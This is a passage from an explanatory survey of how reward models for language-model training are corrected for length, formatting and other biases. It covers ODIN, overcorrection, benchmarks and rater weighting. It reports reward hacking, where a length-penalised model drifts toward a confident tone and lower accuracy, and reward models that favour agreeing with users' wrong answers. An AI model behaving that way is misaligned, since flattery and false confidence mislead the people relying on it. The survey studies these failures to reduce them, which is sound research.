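- A penalty that keeps the two outputs from using the same combination of the network's internal features.

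The method also fixes the overall size of each output's weights, because otherwise the network could satisfy the penalties by setting the quality output to zero. After training the network, the developer drops the length output and trains the language model on the quality output alone.

The researchers trained on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Humans chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

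| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN*, quality output only | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

*ODIN* reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to almost zero. When humans chose the shorter response, the ordinary model was wrong most of the time. *ODIN* was more accurate in these cases, but still below chance. It may have rewarded some other feature of the longer responses, or these votes may have been harder to predict.

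Unlike most of its successors, *ODIN* included a human evaluation. Eight college students compared answers from models trained with *ODIN* against answers from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The researchers matched the models by average length and used 60 prompts at each of three lengths. The students preferred *ODIN*'s answers at all three lengths, and by a wider margin when the answers were longer. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only eight students took part.

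The correlation penalty assumes that good content is unrelated to length, as does the regression on graded scores. If the longer responses in the data really are more thorough, the quality output can't fully reflect that thoroughness. Human choices alone aren't enough to determine why raters prefer longer responses, so the slightly lower accuracy could mean that *ODIN* discarded either a bias or something useful.

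### Newer corrections and overcorrection

By 2026, several leading reward models had the opposite bias, against wordy answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer. The short answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones had been trained on data selected to remove that preference, but this overcorrected, and they picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy.

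Fein and colleagues used the pairs of correct answers, a form of style rewrite, to find and remove the direction in each model's internal representation that separates wordy answers from short ones. Because both answers in a pair are correct, correctness can't explain the difference. The correction reduced the older model's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against them. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used each corrected model to pick the best of 64 responses, results on length-controlled AlpacaEval improved for four of the five models.

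Wordiness does not make a mathematical answer more correct, but in an essay the direction that represents wordiness may also represent useful detail. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for essays.

The fix worked less well for other biases. The reward models agreed with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time on questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The models penalised caution too. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average, although removing a direction for uncertainty helped. Similarly, crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues found more errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones.

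*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a way to correct reward models for length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words copied from the prompt. The method finds the network units most correlated with each feature, less than 2% of the total, and replaces their activity with a typical value. The table shows how one reward model did on RM-Bench with this method and with two earlier ones that adjust only for length. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard pairs.

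| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty on length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Units linked to style replaced | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the estimated effect of length gained 30 points on hard pairs but lost 29 on easy ones. The uncorrected model had scored about 39 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones, while the corrected model scored about 20 points higher on hard pairs. The method had replaced a preference for elaborate responses with a weaker one for plain responses. Shinoda and colleagues stress that their own method avoids such trade-offs, but it hardly changed this model's results. On a second model, their method gained 1.9 points on hard pairs and lost 0.5 on easy ones. Any gain on hard pairs, including the gains of 2.0 and 2.7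 points in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), should be read alongside the change on easy pairs.

*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a newer test from real human votes. It searches 140,000 Arena votes for pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other, had at least as much formatting, and lost. A reward model passes if it agrees with the voter. This tests whether a model can recognise exceptions to the usual preference for longer responses, but a model that always picks the shorter response would get a perfect score. The selection also favours noisy votes. If two responses are equally good and the longer one wins 60% of the votes, the test keeps only the other 40%, and a model that correctly predicts the average voter fails on all of them.

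### What happens after training

Good scores on such tests don't guarantee a good language model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for length, and compared the strongest penalty with none.

| Measure | No length charge | Strongest length charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
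| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Its scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that suppressing one way to get a high reward shifts training toward others, in this case a confident tone. Expressions of doubt add length, and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further discourages them. The shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning.

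A correction can avoid such damage. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that language models trained with its length-corrected rewards kept or improved their performance on tests of mathematics, reading and trivia. The only way to know whether a correction has done damage is to test the trained model.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. They construct four starting language models. The reward model and all its test scores are the same for each, but training succeeds with one and fails with another because the models tend to write different responses, which the fixed set doesn't contain. They recommend using the corrected reward to train models or select responses, starting from at least two language models, and then measuring correctness,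 length, confidence and agreement with users. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed was reported with enough information to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

The recommendation still leaves out human raters. A fuller test would show people responses from models trained with and without the correction, ask which they prefer, and have experts check the responses' claims separately. If people like the corrected model's answers less and the experts find that those answers omit something important, the correction has discarded useful content.

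### Training on mixed raters

Some methods give raters different weights in training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each rater reports a win, a loss or a tie for each possible true answer, then gives more weight to examples with reliable labels. Unlike a single consistency factor, these estimates can account for a rater who calls too many ties. But the method assumes that every pair has one true preference, so if most raters like bullet points, someone who consistently prefers prose will look unreliable.

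*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by a trust factor for each rater. As in *am-ELO*, this factor can be negative, which lets the method learn from a malicious rater by reversing their choices. However, it could also reverse choices that reflect a rater's taste. If formatting decides most comparisons, a rater who dislikes bullets may get a negative factor, and the model will treat that person's votes for prose as evidence in favour of bullets.

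Developers could instead remove inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project can't easily screen out such raters when recruiting. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters improves reward models.

The many-facet Rasch model has no direct equivalent among these methods. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) comes close, but it models checklist criteria, not raters. Each criterion has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. If every slope is 1, the formula is the Rasch model.

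### Personalized rewards

A personalized reward model also uses information about the user, so it can reward bullets for one person and prose for another. Progress has been limited. Raj cites a benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best reward models reach 75.9%, and another on which better prediction of choices was only weakly related to better responses after training.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that using information about a user isn't enough to make people prefer an answer. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer drawing on personal memories and the other not. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and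 49.3%.

The researchers then fitted a reward model with twelve features, three of them about the use of memories. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data, compared with 59.6% for a judge model and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. Although the memories differ between users, the twelve weights are the same for everyone, so the model has learned how people in general want an assistant to use memories about them. It has not learned each person's taste in style.

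Earlier attempts to estimate individual tastes suggest that a reward model with separate weights for each user would need far more choices per person. It would also lose the safeguard of pooling many people's choices, which gives any one person's mistakes little influence. For example, if a user takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, a personalized reward will train the assistant to sound more confident for that user.

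### Keeping only strong preferences

A common way to deal with noise is to train only on strong preferences. When participants in the memory study repeated their judgments, they preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, but 73.9% after a strong preference and 58.6% after a slight one. The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 usable judgments.

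The evidence for this decision is weak. The two rates come from 46 and 29 comparisons, and the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. Strong preferences are probably more stable, but the study can't show by how much. Because the researchers also tested their reward model on strong preferences, its 72.8% accuracy is little evidence of how well it predicts closer choices.

Keeping only strong preferences can also bring back differences in how raters use a scale. The two raters in the earlier example have thresholds for "much better" of 0.5 and 2 logits. When response A is 1 logit better than B, the first rater labels one of the two responses "much better" in 80% of comparisons, and the second does so in 32%. After filtering, the first rater has two and a half times as much influence as the second, although both may have the same preferences.

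The filter also exaggerates the rewards. The first rater favours A in enough of the strong verdicts to imply a gap of 1.2 logits, and the second rater in enough to imply 1.7. Training on either rater's strong verdicts would change the language model more than the true gap of 1 logit would, as if the developer had lowered *β*.

The slight preferences may contain information that the strong ones lack. If raters call a response "much better" mainly when it is visibly longer or neater, and "slightly better" when it avoids a small factual error, the filter keeps the choices about style and discards those about accuracy. The pairwise loss can be used with noisy choices, since the model still learns a slightly higher reward for A if raters disagree but choose A more often over many votes. With enough data, a developer can keep the slight preferences and estimate each rater's threshold for "much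 better".
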